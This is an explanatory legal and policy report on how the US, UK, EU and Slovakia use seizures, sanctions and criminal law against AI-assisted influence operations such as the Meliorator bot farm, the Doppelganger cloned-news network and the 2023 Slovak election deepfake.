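# Legal action against state-linked, AI-enabled influence operations: seizures, sanctions and indictments

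## The operations, the legal measures and what each measure requires

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a foreign public while hiding who is behind it. Its operators, the people who plan, run or produce it, may open fake social media accounts, copy the look of a newspaper's website or fabricate a recording, so that a government's message reaches readers who would discount it if they knew its source. An operation is state-linked when a government directs it, pays for it or approves it, whether officials or contractors do the work. Many operators live in the sponsoring country, where the target country's courts cannot reach them. But they often rely on people and firms in the target country to host, fund, carry or publish the material, and the courts can reach those local partners.

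European Union officials call this foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), the legal act behind the EU's sanctions for Russian destabilisation, cites the EU diplomatic service's definition of FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour that harms or could harm political processes. If the deception itself breaks no law, a government has to find a law that the operators broke in carrying it out, or use a measure that requires no offence.

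Influence operations are much older than AI, which mostly makes them cheaper to staff. A bot farm, for example, uses software and staff to run many fake social media accounts at once. Each account needs a name, a face, a biography and something to post, and image and text generators can supply all of that in bulk. Language models also translate, so a small office can write for readers whose language nobody in it speaks well. AI can also produce deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. With some recorded speech and inexpensive software, people can now fake a politician's voice, which used to take a good impressionist.

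### Three operations

In July 2024 the FBI seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts used by a Russian bot farm that ran on software called Meliorator, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*. The operators had used AI to help create fictitious people for the accounts, many of them posing as Americans. The FBI's affidavits, sworn statements supporting the warrants, trace the software to a deputy editor-in-chief at the Russian state broadcaster RT. They trace the group that used it to an officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, who had Kremlin approval and funding. X suspended the remaining accounts. The department announced no charges.

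Doppelganger is a network of cloned news sites. Its operators register addresses such as washingtonpost.pm, publish Russian government messaging there under a real newspaper's name, and draw readers in through fake profiles and paid advertisements, some of which they made with AI tools. The Moscow firm behind it, the Social Design Agency (SDA), has been under EU sanctions since 2023. In September 2024, US prosecutors announced the seizure of 32 domains (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation Targeting Audiences*). On 16 November 2026, EU ministers announced further sanctions in the Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026). They sanctioned the SDA under a second set of rules, along with 24 of its staff (Martin, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin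 disinformation contractor*, 2026). The network was running at the time. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, a private firm that tracks such operations, documents a new wave of its posts in October.

Nobody has established who made the clip in the Slovak case, and no link to any state has been proven. The clip spread online two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, the cloned voices of Monika Tódová, a journalist, and Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss electoral fraud. The sound was poor and the picture was a still image with subtitles, but the clip reached thousands of people, according to the International Press Institute's article *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*. Tódová filed a criminal complaint.

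The evidence for a state link is strongest for Doppelganger, where the FBI obtained the operators' strategy notes and project proposals. The Council of the EU says the Russian Presidential Administration funds, directs and supervises the SDA's projects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026). The public case for Meliorator rests on the FBI's affidavits, which are detailed, but with no defendant in court, nobody has had the chance to contest them.

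### Four legal measures

A government can take four main measures against operators abroad. It can search or seize what they use, put them under sanctions, indict them, or try them. A sanctions listing, which Americans call a designation, is an executive decision to freeze a named person's assets and forbid dealings with them. An indictment is a formal criminal charge that a US grand jury has approved, not a finding of guilt.

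| Measure | Who decides | Standard | Must the target be present? | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search or seizure (US) | A judge, on a sworn affidavit | Probable cause | No | In a seizure, control of the domain or other property; in a search, the privacy of the account |
| Sanctions listing (US) | The Treasury, under powers from the President | "Reason to believe" | No | Use of any assets within US jurisdiction |
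| Sanctions listing (UK) | A minister | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" | No | Use of assets in the UK and, usually, entry to the country |
| Sanctions listing (EU) | The Council, by unanimity | A "sufficiently solid factual basis" | No | Use of assets in the EU, funds from anyone there, and entry |
| Indictment (US) | A grand jury | Probable cause | No | Nothing at once, but travel to any country that might extradite becomes risky |
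| Trial (US) | Normally a jury | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, for an individual facing a felony charge, at least when the trial begins | Liberty, money or both |

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for every warrant. Roughly, this means a reasonable basis for believing that a crime has taken place and that the thing to be searched or seized is connected to it. The judge normally hears only the government's side. The government does not have to name a culprit publicly, because the warrant concerns a domain or an account. The Meliorator announcement, for example, refers to "Individual A", "Individual B" and "FSB Officer 1". A search gives investigators the contents of an account but leaves the account online, so the remaining Meliorator profiles stayed up until X removed them under its own terms of service.

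Grand jurors apply the same standard when they approve an indictment, so an indictment needs no more proof than a search warrant, though it must accuse a particular person. A federal grand jury consists of 16 to 23 ordinary citizens, at least 12 of whom must agree to indict. They hear the prosecutor's evidence in private, with no judge or defence lawyer in the room.

Sanctions work differently, because no judge or jury approves them beforehand. In the United States, the power usually comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The President delegates it by executive order to the Treasury Secretary, whose Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people who meet the order's criteria. OFAC describes its burden as "reason to believe", according to the National Law Review's *DC Circuit Affirms OFAC's Broad Discretion to Deny De-Listing Requests*. A court paper in *Okko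 v. Lew* uses similar wording, justifying a 2008 listing under the Belarus sanctions by information that gave OFAC "reasons to believe". The National Law Review adds that in practice OFAC demands far more evidence than that minimum, with lawsuits in mind.

A listed person can sue afterwards, but on unfavourable terms. In November 2024, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) read the classified file in private, found "substantial evidence" for the listings at issue and upheld them. In *Rakhimov v. Gacki*, a man whom OFAC had listed for collaborating with a criminal group received his file with the classified parts blacked out. The same court rejected his constitutional due process claim because he had not shown substantial ties to the United States. Most employees of a Moscow propaganda contractor would presumably fail for the same reason.

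British law sets a similarly low bar. Under section 11 of the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018*, a minister needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone is an "involved person". That covers anyone who took part in the activity, acts on behalf of a participant, belongs to a participating body or is associated with one. Under an urgent procedure, the minister may list someone on public-interest grounds without meeting the suspicion test if the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada already has similar sanctions on them. The listing lapses after 56 days. The minister can extend it once, for another 56 days, and after that must have reasonable grounds. On the ordinary test, the American Bar Association's *Sanctions Designations & Challenges in the UK* quotes a ruling by Mr Justice Jay that "reasonable grounds to suspect" "does not import a standard of proof". The minister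 must assess all the available material, and a court will only ask whether that assessment was reasonable.

Article 4 of the EU's 2024 decision, reproduced as first adopted in *EU - Decision 2024/2643 - Russia* (Respectus, 2024), requires the Council to decide unanimously whom to sanction, on a proposal from a member state or the EU's foreign policy chief. The Council then sends the person its reasons, or publishes a notice if it has no address, and invites a reply. It does this after the decision because a warning would give the target time to move the money. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-147/25* (2026) confirms that authorities may freeze funds without notice or a hearing, so long as they supply the grounds as soon as possible afterwards.

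When someone challenges a sanctions listing, EU judges ask whether it has a "sufficiently solid factual basis". *Kadi II ECJ confirms annulment of Mr Kadi's EU listing*, an account of a 2013 terrorism case by the law firm Carter-Ruck, describes how the Court set out this test and notes that the Court allowed reasons based on suspicion. Governments do meet the test. In September 2025, the EU's General Court found a solid enough basis for listing the Russian businessman Alisher Usmanov, according to eucrim's *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia*.

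Case C-147/25 concerned a Lithuanian electricity importer whose funds the authorities had frozen, partly on the argument that Russia's president can control any company operating in Russia. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in September 2026 that a regime's autocratic character does not prove control over a particular company. National courts must look for direct evidence, or for a specific, precise and consistent set of indications. The judgment was about ownership and control, not propaganda, but by the same reasoning, a government that wants to tie a Moscow contractor to the Kremlin should expect to need evidence about that contractor, rather than a general account of how Russia works.

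The European listing standard is probably the strictest of the three, since judges verify the facts alleged, but all three give a government far more discretion than a criminal trial would. According to Martin, the SDA staff whom the EU listed in November 2026 included caricaturists and a system administrator. Supporting the operation or being associated with those who run it can be enough for a listing, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove what each person did and with what intent.

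The prosecutor would also have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, which the US Supreme Court made a constitutional requirement for every element of a crime in *In re Winship* (1970). Under the federal rule, *Fed. R. Crim. P. 43* (Justia), a defendant must attend the first appearance, the plea, every stage of the trial and the sentencing. The exceptions give little help against operators abroad. One covers minor offences, but only if the defendant consents in writing. Another covers organisations, so a firm like the SDA could in principle stand trial without any of its staff present, but only if it sent a lawyer. In *Crosby v. United States* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the rule forbids trying someone who is missing when the trial begins, though a trial can continue if the defendant absconds after it starts. Several European countries allow trials in absentia, meaning without the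 defendant present, under varying conditions.

A judge can sign a warrant, ministers can freeze assets and a grand jury can approve charges while the operator remains in Moscow. In the United States, at least, a trial cannot begin until the operator is in court. Few of the people who run these operations ever stand trial, even though operators sometimes travel, some of their partners live in the countries they target, and investigators in the Doppelganger case have the names, the employer's identity and internal documents.

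## Identifying the operator, and the Slovak audio deepfake where nobody was identified

A government must identify people or organizations before it can sanction or charge them. Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and on whose behalf. Investigators usually start with the content the public saw and trace it to the account that posted it, then to the servers and web addresses behind the account, then to whoever paid for them, and finally to a government. Different people hold the evidence for each step, and an investigation can stall at any step.

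### From a post to a government

Anyone can examine the content for clues such as translation errors, posting hours that fit an office day in another time zone, or an image that appeared in an earlier campaign. These clues can connect one post to others, but they are weak evidence of who made it, since an operator can easily plant or delete a Russian file name. Analysts also have to establish that a suspected deepfake is fake. That should get easier in the EU, where the AI Act gave providers of older generative systems until December 2026 to mark their output in machine-readable form, according to Teraz.sk's *AI Act zakazuje aplikácie na falošné intímne zábery bez súhlasu* (2026). Such a mark can show that a file is synthetic, and perhaps which tool produced it, but it does not identify the customer, and people who run an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

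Tracing an account to its operator is harder because the platform holds the evidence. A social media company typically keeps the email address or phone number given at sign-up, the IP address of each login, and a card number if the account bought advertising. Researchers outside the company see only behaviour, such as forty accounts posting the same sentence within a minute. This can show that someone is coordinating the accounts, but it rarely identifies that person. Police can demand the company's records with a warrant or court order if the company is under their courts' jurisdiction or chooses to cooperate.

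An email or IP address may then lead to a server, a mail system or a set of domains. The firms that register and host these have customer names, contact details and payment records. Operators often give false names, but they also reuse email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets, and one that recurs across twenty domains can expose a whole network. The FBI used records like these in the Meliorator case.

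Invoices and bank transfers can show who funded the work. Linking the payer to a government is usually the hardest step. A Moscow company may have private clients as well as state contracts, and its staff may share the Kremlin's opinions without taking its instructions. The best evidence is internal, such as contracts, minutes, intercepted messages, or planning documents like the ones the FBI obtained on Doppelganger. Intelligence agencies sometimes hold equally good evidence but will not publish it for fear of exposing a source, so the public has to take a government's word.

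A long campaign almost inevitably produces some of this evidence, because somebody has to renew the domains, pay the staff and buy the advertisements. A single audio file may leave none, because one person can make it on a laptop with a free tool, send it from a throwaway account to a few sympathetic people and delete the account, without registering a domain or paying anyone. Phone companies log the calls they carry, which helped American investigators trace a January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden. A file passed through private messaging accounts leaves far less for an outsider to trace.

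### The clip of 28 September 2023

The Slovak clip was close to that extreme. It runs for 2 minutes 13 seconds over photographs of the politician Michal Šimečka and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The International Press Institute (IPI) published a translated transcript in a case study produced with the German newspaper taz. In it, the Šimečka voice talks about buying votes in Roma settlements, and the two voices discuss how to pay Tódová in a way nobody could call a bribe. The case study also reconstructs the day the clip spread, a Thursday two days before the election.

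| Bratislava time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 10:43 | The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reports a statement by Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accusing the US of interfering in the Slovak election |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin posts the clip on his Telegram channel, forwarding it from an account called "Gabika Ha" |
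| About 15:05 | Peter Marček posts it on Facebook |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová a link, and Denník N reports the clip to the police |
| 15:58 | Denník N publishes a short statement calling it a hoax |
| 16:41 | The police warn the public about manipulated recordings |
| 21:51 | The news agency AFP publishes a full analysis |

Harabin, a former justice minister and president of the Supreme Court who supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine, was the first person known to share the clip publicly. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), an investigation for the Ján Kuciak Investigative Centre, reports that more than 13,000 users viewed it on that channel. It reached far more people on Facebook, where Marček, a former member of parliament who visited Russian-occupied Crimea in 2018, posted it on two personal accounts and drew about 50,000 views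 and 3,236 reshares. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) reports that Marček had "no doubt" the recording was real and told Šimečka and Tódová to expect the police.

Robert Barca, who checks facts for AFP under a contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, counted more than 100,000 views of the clip on Facebook and another 30,000 for a single Instagram post. These figures are probably low, because most of the sharing on Facebook went through personal profiles, which the monitoring tool CrowdTangle did not cover, and people also sent the clip by chain email, sometimes with a transcript.

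The timing made an official answer awkward because Slovak law bans campaigning and publishing information about the candidates from 48 hours before election day until voting ends. According to The Dial, the authorities felt able to say only that the recording concerned the chairman of one of the parties. The police warning named nobody. Denník N and AFP both published corrections during the ban, but speed was the bigger difficulty. Denník N's first denial came nearly four hours after Harabin's post, and AFP's analysis took another six.

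The platforms responded unevenly. About three hours after the clip appeared, the Council for Media Services, the Slovak media regulator, asked the main social networks to block it or label it as fake. The Dial reports that TikTok acted first and that Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening. Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023) reports that Meta did not answer a removal request, and that its policy on manipulated media covered only video. The two accounts may both be right if they refer to different copies. Facebook labelled Marček's post as false the same day but did not delete it, and it was still up when Kőváry Sólymos published in November. Telegram left the clip online.

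### Where the trail stopped

Investigators largely completed the first step of attribution. Barca found unnatural intonation at particular points in the recording, and the Interior Ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats also judged it artificial. Both relied on careful listening and expert opinion, because Barca knew of no affordable and reliable detector for AI-generated audio. Josef Šlerka, a Czech data analyst who examined the clip, could not tell which technique its maker had used. The maker might have trained a model on the two voices, or recorded the dialogue and used AI to dub it.

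The second step ended at a display name, "Gabika Ha", which belonged to a hidden personal account. Outsiders cannot trace a message back past such an account. Its user may not have been the first to send the clip, since copies could have circulated earlier in closed groups. The file's metadata gave only a creation time, which shows when someone saved this version of the video, and the audio could be older.

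The one lead came from Kőváry Sólymos, who found that Harabin had forwarded material from the account 27 times since July 2021, including photographs of himself meeting supporters at a town festival three weeks before the election. Whoever posted those photographs had apparently spent the day with him. Harabin said he did not remember sharing anything like the clip, and hung up when asked whether the account belonged to his wife, Gabriela. In March 2024 his spokesman told taz that posting the clip had been a "private decision". The account has since disappeared, and nobody has established who used it.

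There is no public evidence on the third and fourth steps. No server, domain or payment has come to light, and the maker may not have needed any. The argument for Russian involvement therefore links the content directly to the state, based on timing, theme and sympathy.

In his statement that morning, Naryshkin accused Washington of using blackmail and bribery to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia. The Slovak foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador over the statement, and the embassy denied interfering. The next evening the Russian state channel Rossiya 1 aired an election report in which Harabin suggested the vote was rigged. Harabin and Marček, the clip's most effective distributors, both take the Kremlin's side on Ukraine, and the clip damaged the party that Moscow least wanted to win. Daniel Milo, who then headed the Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, worked on the hypothesis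 that Russia was behind the clip, and told The Dial that a Russian operative would have done it this way. But he also told Denník N that the centre could not prove a connection between the clip and Naryshkin's statement.

The sources disagree on which came first. The Dial puts the statement two hours after Harabin's post, while the timeline in IPI's case study puts RIA Novosti's report at 9:43, before the file was created. Both seem to be mistaken. RIA Novosti published at 11:43 in Moscow, which was 10:43 in Bratislava. The file already existed by then, so whoever made it was not reacting to the agency's report. They may have seen the intelligence service's own press release, if it went out early enough, or known about it in advance, but they may have done neither.

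Coincidence is more plausible than it sounds. Anyone who wanted to smear a candidate without giving them time to reply would choose the start of the silence. Election fraud was also already a popular theme. Robert Fico's party, Smer, and the far-right party Republika had both campaigned on the possibility of it, and 54% of Slovak voters feared it, according to a survey that Kőváry Sólymos cites. The recording also matches Naryshkin's statement only loosely. Naryshkin accused the Americans, but the voices in the transcript never mention the United States. They talk about Roma settlements and a bribed journalist. Both are themes of Slovak domestic politics, and the second had featured in Slovak politicians' attacks on Tódová for years.

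IPI's case study nevertheless concludes that the affair shows how Russia conducts its information war. It presents good evidence that pro-Russian politicians spread the clip, but none that any government was behind it, so the clip does not count as state-linked. Russian involvement remains plausible, but a Slovak with a personal grudge could also have made the clip.

### Whether the clip decided the election

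Fico's Smer won with 22.9% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18%. Because some polls had put Šimečka ahead, commentators abroad wondered whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake. The Dial states without qualification in its subtitle that it was, but acknowledges in the article that nobody can measure the effect.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that this story gives the clip too much credit. Part of the apparent upset was polling error, because distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. The exit polls are especially poor evidence of a late swing, though some commentators cited them as such. People answer an exit poll after voting, so anyone the clip had turned against Šimečka would already have been recorded as voting for someone else, and a gap between the poll and the count suggests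 that the poll was inaccurate.

They also argue that Fico had a receptive audience with or without the clip. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media profiles had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, moving from Crimea to Covid-19 to Ukraine as the news changed. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation. Many felt a long-standing affinity with Russia, were tired of the war and worried about energy prices. One could add that the people readiest to believe in a rigged election were probably not Šimečka's voters anyway, so the clip may have mostly confirmed what its audience already thought.

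The size of the gap also suggests that the clip did not decide the election. About three million people voted, so a five-point gap is roughly 150,000 votes. For the clip to create that gap, about 75,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka to Fico. Barca counted a little over 130,000 views, some of them repeats and many by people who already disliked Šimečka. The clip could account for the result only if it also spread very widely through uncounted emails and private messages, or if it was extraordinarily persuasive. It could still have kept some people at home or swayed a few undecided voters, who made up 30% of the electorate a week before it appeared.

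De Nadal and Jančárik argue against treating the clip as the explanation for Fico's victory, and nobody has produced evidence that overturns their argument. But they do not conclude that deepfakes are harmless. They think researchers underestimate how much false material people see in private messaging apps, particularly in countries where few people trust the news. They also emphasize the role of politicians, who can promote a fake while claiming to believe it is genuine.

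### The criminal complaint

Tódová's complaint to the police alleged defamation and damage to the rights of others, according to IPI. Neither offence required her to show that the clip had changed the election result. Defamation in Slovak law means, roughly, making a false factual claim about someone that could seriously harm their standing, work or family life. The second offence covers seriously harming a person's rights by deceiving others. A recording in which a journalist appears to negotiate a bribe seems to fit the first offence well and arguably fits the second.

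A prosecutor apparently disagreed. IPI's case study dates the refusal to investigate to 9 January 2024, and Tódová told taz that she understood the reason to be the lack of a recognisable offence. Not having a suspect would not in itself have prevented an investigation, since Slovak authorities can open a case about an act before they accuse anyone.

Two months later the position seems to have changed. In an update of 6 March 2024, Women Press Freedom, a group that supports women journalists, welcomed a prosecutor's decision to investigate and reported that Tódová had testified that day. Both accounts can be true, because the January refusal need not have been final. Under Slovak procedure, a complainant can challenge a refusal and a more senior prosecutor can overturn it. A successful challenge is the most likely explanation, but neither organisation describes one. No suspect, charge or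 final decision in the case is publicly known.

Czech prosecutors faced a similar problem under a criminal code with the same roots. Gřivna (2026) explains in *Criminal liability for the use of deepfake technology* that before 2025 they had to infer liability for deepfakes from older offences, an approach Gřivna considers insufficient. The Czech parliament then amended the code to cover deepfakes directly. Gřivna accepts that legislation was necessary but thinks the new provisions are flawed and could lead to excessive punishment.

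In December 2025 Slovakia's parliament created an offence of obstructing an election campaign, in a new § 351a of the Criminal Code. Under *Zákon č. 416/2025 Z. z.* (2025), it is an offence to break the rules on campaigning, or the 48-hour silence, "in connection with a foreign power or foreign agent". The maximum sentence is one year in prison, and companies can also be liable. The act took effect on 27 December 2025. Petitioners have since challenged it in the Constitutional Court, at least over its separate changes to criminal procedure, according to the official gazette, Zbierka zákonov (2026).

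This offence depends on when someone publishes and with whom they are connected, not on deception, so it applies to true information as well as false and is not specific to deepfakes. It cannot cover the 2023 clip, because criminal laws do not apply to earlier conduct. Even if it had existed then, it would not have helped much. Prosecutors would have had to prove a foreign connection, which Milo's centre could not do, and the offence would not have covered a Slovak forger working alone. The next amendment to the Criminal Code, *Zákon č. 44/2026 Z. z* (2026), deals with damage to war graves and Holocaust memorials and adds nothing on deepfakes.

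### The people who shared it

Nobody knew who made the clip, so no legal action could be taken against its maker. The best-known people to share it were two former public officials, who posted it under their own names in Slovakia. If the clip was part of a foreign operation, they would have been its local partners, knowingly or not, and Slovak courts could have tried them.

For defamation, a prosecutor would have had to prove intent, which under Slovak law requires only that the person knew harm was possible and accepted it. Even so, a court might well have found only carelessness, because Marček publicly maintained that the recording was real and told Kőváry Sólymos that he receives about 300 messages and posts what he likes. By the evening of 28 September, both supposed speakers had denied the conversation, AFP had published its analysis and Facebook had put a warning on the post, but Marček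 left it up for at least another five weeks. He would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake for that period, though a defence lawyer would reply that failing to delete a post is different from publishing one.

Slovak prosecutors sometimes charge individuals over social media posts. *Uznesenie* (2020), a decision by the district prosecutor's office in the town of Martin (Okresná prokuratúra Martin), concerns a woman charged with defamation for a Facebook status she posted that March. The prosecutor dropped the case in October, before any trial.

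The election silence offered another route, and a breach is easier to prove because it does not depend on whether the information is false. But enforcement is weak. During the 2024 presidential election, the interior minister, Matúš Šutaj Eštok, shared recordings of a television debate programme on social media, allegedly in breach of the campaign rules. A district office in Bratislava rejected a prosecutor's complaint, and the prosecutor appealed in March 2025, according to TASR's *Prosecutor Appeals in Case of Sutaj Estok's Alleged Election Interference*. Šutaj Eštok's own ministry dismissed the appeal that May because he had only shared material that a broadcaster had aired lawfully, as TASR's *Interior Ministry Rejects Appeal over Presidential Campaign Interference* reports. Harabin and Marček could not have used that defence for a forged recording, but neither is publicly known to have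 faced proceedings over it.

A case against either man would probably have ended in a modest penalty, if any. Its main value would have been in helping investigators trace the source. Telegram normally ties an account to a phone number, and Harabin had been reposting pictures from "Gabika Ha" for two years. Investigators could have asked Telegram for the number and asked Harabin, as a witness, who used the account, although Slovak law would have let him refuse any answer that might incriminate him or a close relative.

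## Finding an offence when lying to voters is not itself a crime

Unlike the Slovak authorities, who had a fake recording and two victims but no suspect, American prosecutors in the Doppelganger case had many suspects, including the firm, its founder and the Kremlin official they believed was giving the instructions. They still had to find a crime, because US law has no general offence of spreading disinformation.

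Congress would struggle to make lying to voters a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, holding that the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies. The government can still punish lies that cause a specific legal harm, such as fraud, perjury and defamation, and it can probably punish lies about how or when to vote. But an article urging Americans to stop supporting Ukraine is a political opinion, even if its byline is false.

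Operators in Moscow have a weaker claim to that protection. The U.S. government (2026), defending its sanctions on the UN rapporteur Francesca Albanese, quoted a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. But the operators' American readers do have rights, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. A ban on the content of foreign propaganda would invite a similar challenge.

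Prosecutors mostly avoid arguing about the speech itself by looking at the conduct around it: who bought what, from whom, and under whose name. Sometimes that conduct is plainly criminal. In March 2026 the Justice Department seized four domains that it said Iran's intelligence ministry had used to claim credit for hacking, publish stolen data and call for killings. Doppelganger's operators mostly published articles, so prosecutors needed a less obvious legal theory.

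### From a sanctions listing to a seized domain

The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which covers the 32 Doppelganger domains, gives the fullest public version of that theory. Prosecutors had used the same reasoning against the Meliorator bot farm two months earlier. The theory has four steps.

1. Someone behind the operation is under sanctions. IEEPA (50 U.S.C. 1701 and following) lets the President block a foreign person's property during a declared emergency. Executive Order 14024, issued in April 2021, applies this power to Russian activities that include undermining elections. It forbids Americans to provide funds, goods or services to a listed person, or for that person's benefit.
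2. A US company supplies the operation with a web address, which is a service. Unless OFAC has licensed the deal, it breaches the sanctions. The company does not know who its customer is, so it commits no wilful offence. But 50 U.S.C. 1705 also makes it a crime to wilfully cause a breach, and the operator does that by buying the address.
3. The operator pays from abroad. Under 18 U.S.C. 1956(a)(2)(A), it is money laundering to send funds into the United States with the intent to promote certain crimes, and section 1956(c)(7)(D) puts IEEPA violations among them. The money itself can be perfectly clean, because this form of laundering concerns what the money is for, not where it came from.
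4. The government can confiscate property involved in laundering, under 18 U.S.C. 981(a)(1)(A) and 982(a)(1). The domain is such property, so a judge who finds probable cause can sign a warrant to seize it.

The operator has already committed a crime by the end of the second step, but the third matters because of the forfeiture rules. For most sanctions offences, the general forfeiture statute covers the proceeds of the crime, which do not include a web address the operator bought. The laundering provision covers any property "involved in" the transaction. Prosecutors have sometimes used a simpler argument. The Justice Department (2023) described 13 domains belonging to sanctioned persons as IEEPA violations in themselves.

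None of these steps depends on what the website publishes. A listed person who secretly leased an American domain for a recipe blog would break the same laws. The Justice Department has also used the laundering theory against domains in a North Korean scheme that aimed to raise revenue rather than persuade voters.

### Where the theory could fail

If nobody behind the operation is under sanctions, buying the domains does not violate sanctions and the theory fails. Doppelganger came close to this problem, because the operation dates from at least 2022 but the Treasury did not list the SDA, its partner firm Structura or their heads, Ilya Gambashidze and Nikolai Tupikin, until March 2024. For domains bought before the listing, prosecutors must show that the purchase was for the benefit of Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official, who had been under US sanctions since March 2021. Gambashidze's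 notes help because they record Kiriyenko choosing and approving propaganda themes.

The Meliorator case has a similar weakness. The US Department of Justice bases the violation on the use of the domains by the FSB, which was under sanctions. But by the department's own account, the developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022, and the FSB officer did not set up his group until early 2023. A defence lawyer could argue that the earliest purchases were for the broadcaster RT alone, and that the company behind RT was not yet under blocking sanctions. The department's theory more easily covers purchases, renewals and use after the FSB became involved.

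A government can add an operator to its sanctions list as soon as it identifies them, but this makes only later service renewals a crime. A country-wide embargo avoids this problem. US rules on Iran prohibit almost any export of services to the country or its government, so investigators need only show where the service went. Prosecutors would need a different charge for an operation run for a government that Washington has not sanctioned.

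Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which in sanctions cases means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. FBI agents seem to have prepared for this on the day of the SDA listing, when they interviewed a US citizen related to Gambashidze and told that person about the sanctions. Two weeks later, the relative confirmed that Gambashidze knew about them and that he had responded, "what they say about me is not completely true". A junior employee who only renewed the domains could more plausibly claim ignorance.

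Another weakness is that section 1702(b)(3) of IEEPA stops the President from regulating the export of "any information or informational materials", as a court opinion published by FindLaw notes. The same clause covers imports. The U.S. government's *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from a case about sanctions on the International Criminal Court, accepts that this exemption limits those sanctions. A propagandist could argue that seizing a news site's address indirectly blocks its articles. Prosecutors would reply that they are regulating a commercial service and that the operators remain free to publish elsewhere.

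Court rulings give the propagandist's argument some support. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because of this exemption, although those restrictions also targeted services such as web hosting. A site secretly run by a sanctioned firm is a much less sympathetic case than TikTok, which carried the speech of millions of Americans. Free-speech advocates did object when US authorities seized more than 30 Iranian-linked domains in June 2021, including the address of the state broadcaster Press TV (National Security Archive, 2021). But the Doppelganger operators would have to come to court to make the argument, and they have good reasons not to.

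### Other offences prosecutors could use

The theory also needs an American supplier. Where there is none, or where nobody is under sanctions, prosecutors can consider several other offences.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking in counterfeit goods or services (18 U.S.C. 2320) | Knowing use of a counterfeit registered mark, likely to confuse, while trafficking in goods or services | 10 years for a first offence | Covers only sites that copy a brand |
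| Failure to register under FARA (22 U.S.C. 612 and 618) | Wilfully acting within the US as a foreign principal's agent, for example in political activities, without registering | 5 years | The operator is abroad |
| Acting as a foreign government's agent (18 U.S.C. 951) | Acting in the US under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General | 10 years | The operator is abroad |
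| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (18 U.S.C. 371) | An agreement to obstruct a government function by deceit, and an act to further it | 5 years | Deceiving voters is not enough |
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | A scheme to obtain money or property by material lies, using interstate or foreign communications | 20 years in most cases | Votes and opinions are not property |
| Aggravated identity theft (18 U.S.C. 1028A) | Knowing, unauthorised use of a real person's identity during certain other felonies | A fixed 2 years on top of the other sentence | Invented people do not count |

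The trademark offence fits a cloned newspaper well, and prosecutors used it as a second basis for seizing some of the Doppelganger domains. The copied Washington Post site carried the paper's registered marks and a real reporter's name and photograph. The offence applies whether or not the operators are under sanctions. It requires trafficking for "commercial advantage or private financial gain", which is harder to prove when the operators give their articles away. Prosecutors can answer that the law defines gain to include anything of value, and that the operators worked for pay. The offence would not cover Recent Reliable News, because the operators invented that brand.

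FARA, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose it, but it does not forbid propaganda. The charge therefore fits an American partner more easily than someone working from Moscow or Tehran. In 2020 the FBI agent Aaron Stewart, in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Seizure Warrant*, relied on FARA and IEEPA to justify seizing 29 Iranian-linked domains. Fourteen of them had registrars outside the United States, but American organisations ran the registries for all 29. If a defendant never appears in court, prosecutors do not have to address whether leasing such a domain counts as acting "within the United States". The Justice Department has limited criminal FARA charges since February 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign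 Agents Registration Act* (2025).

Section 951 has the same geographical limit and covers only agents of foreign governments, whereas FARA also covers agents of private foreign principals. But Section 951 does not require political activity, so it can apply to someone who only rents servers or recruits writers under a foreign government's direction or control.

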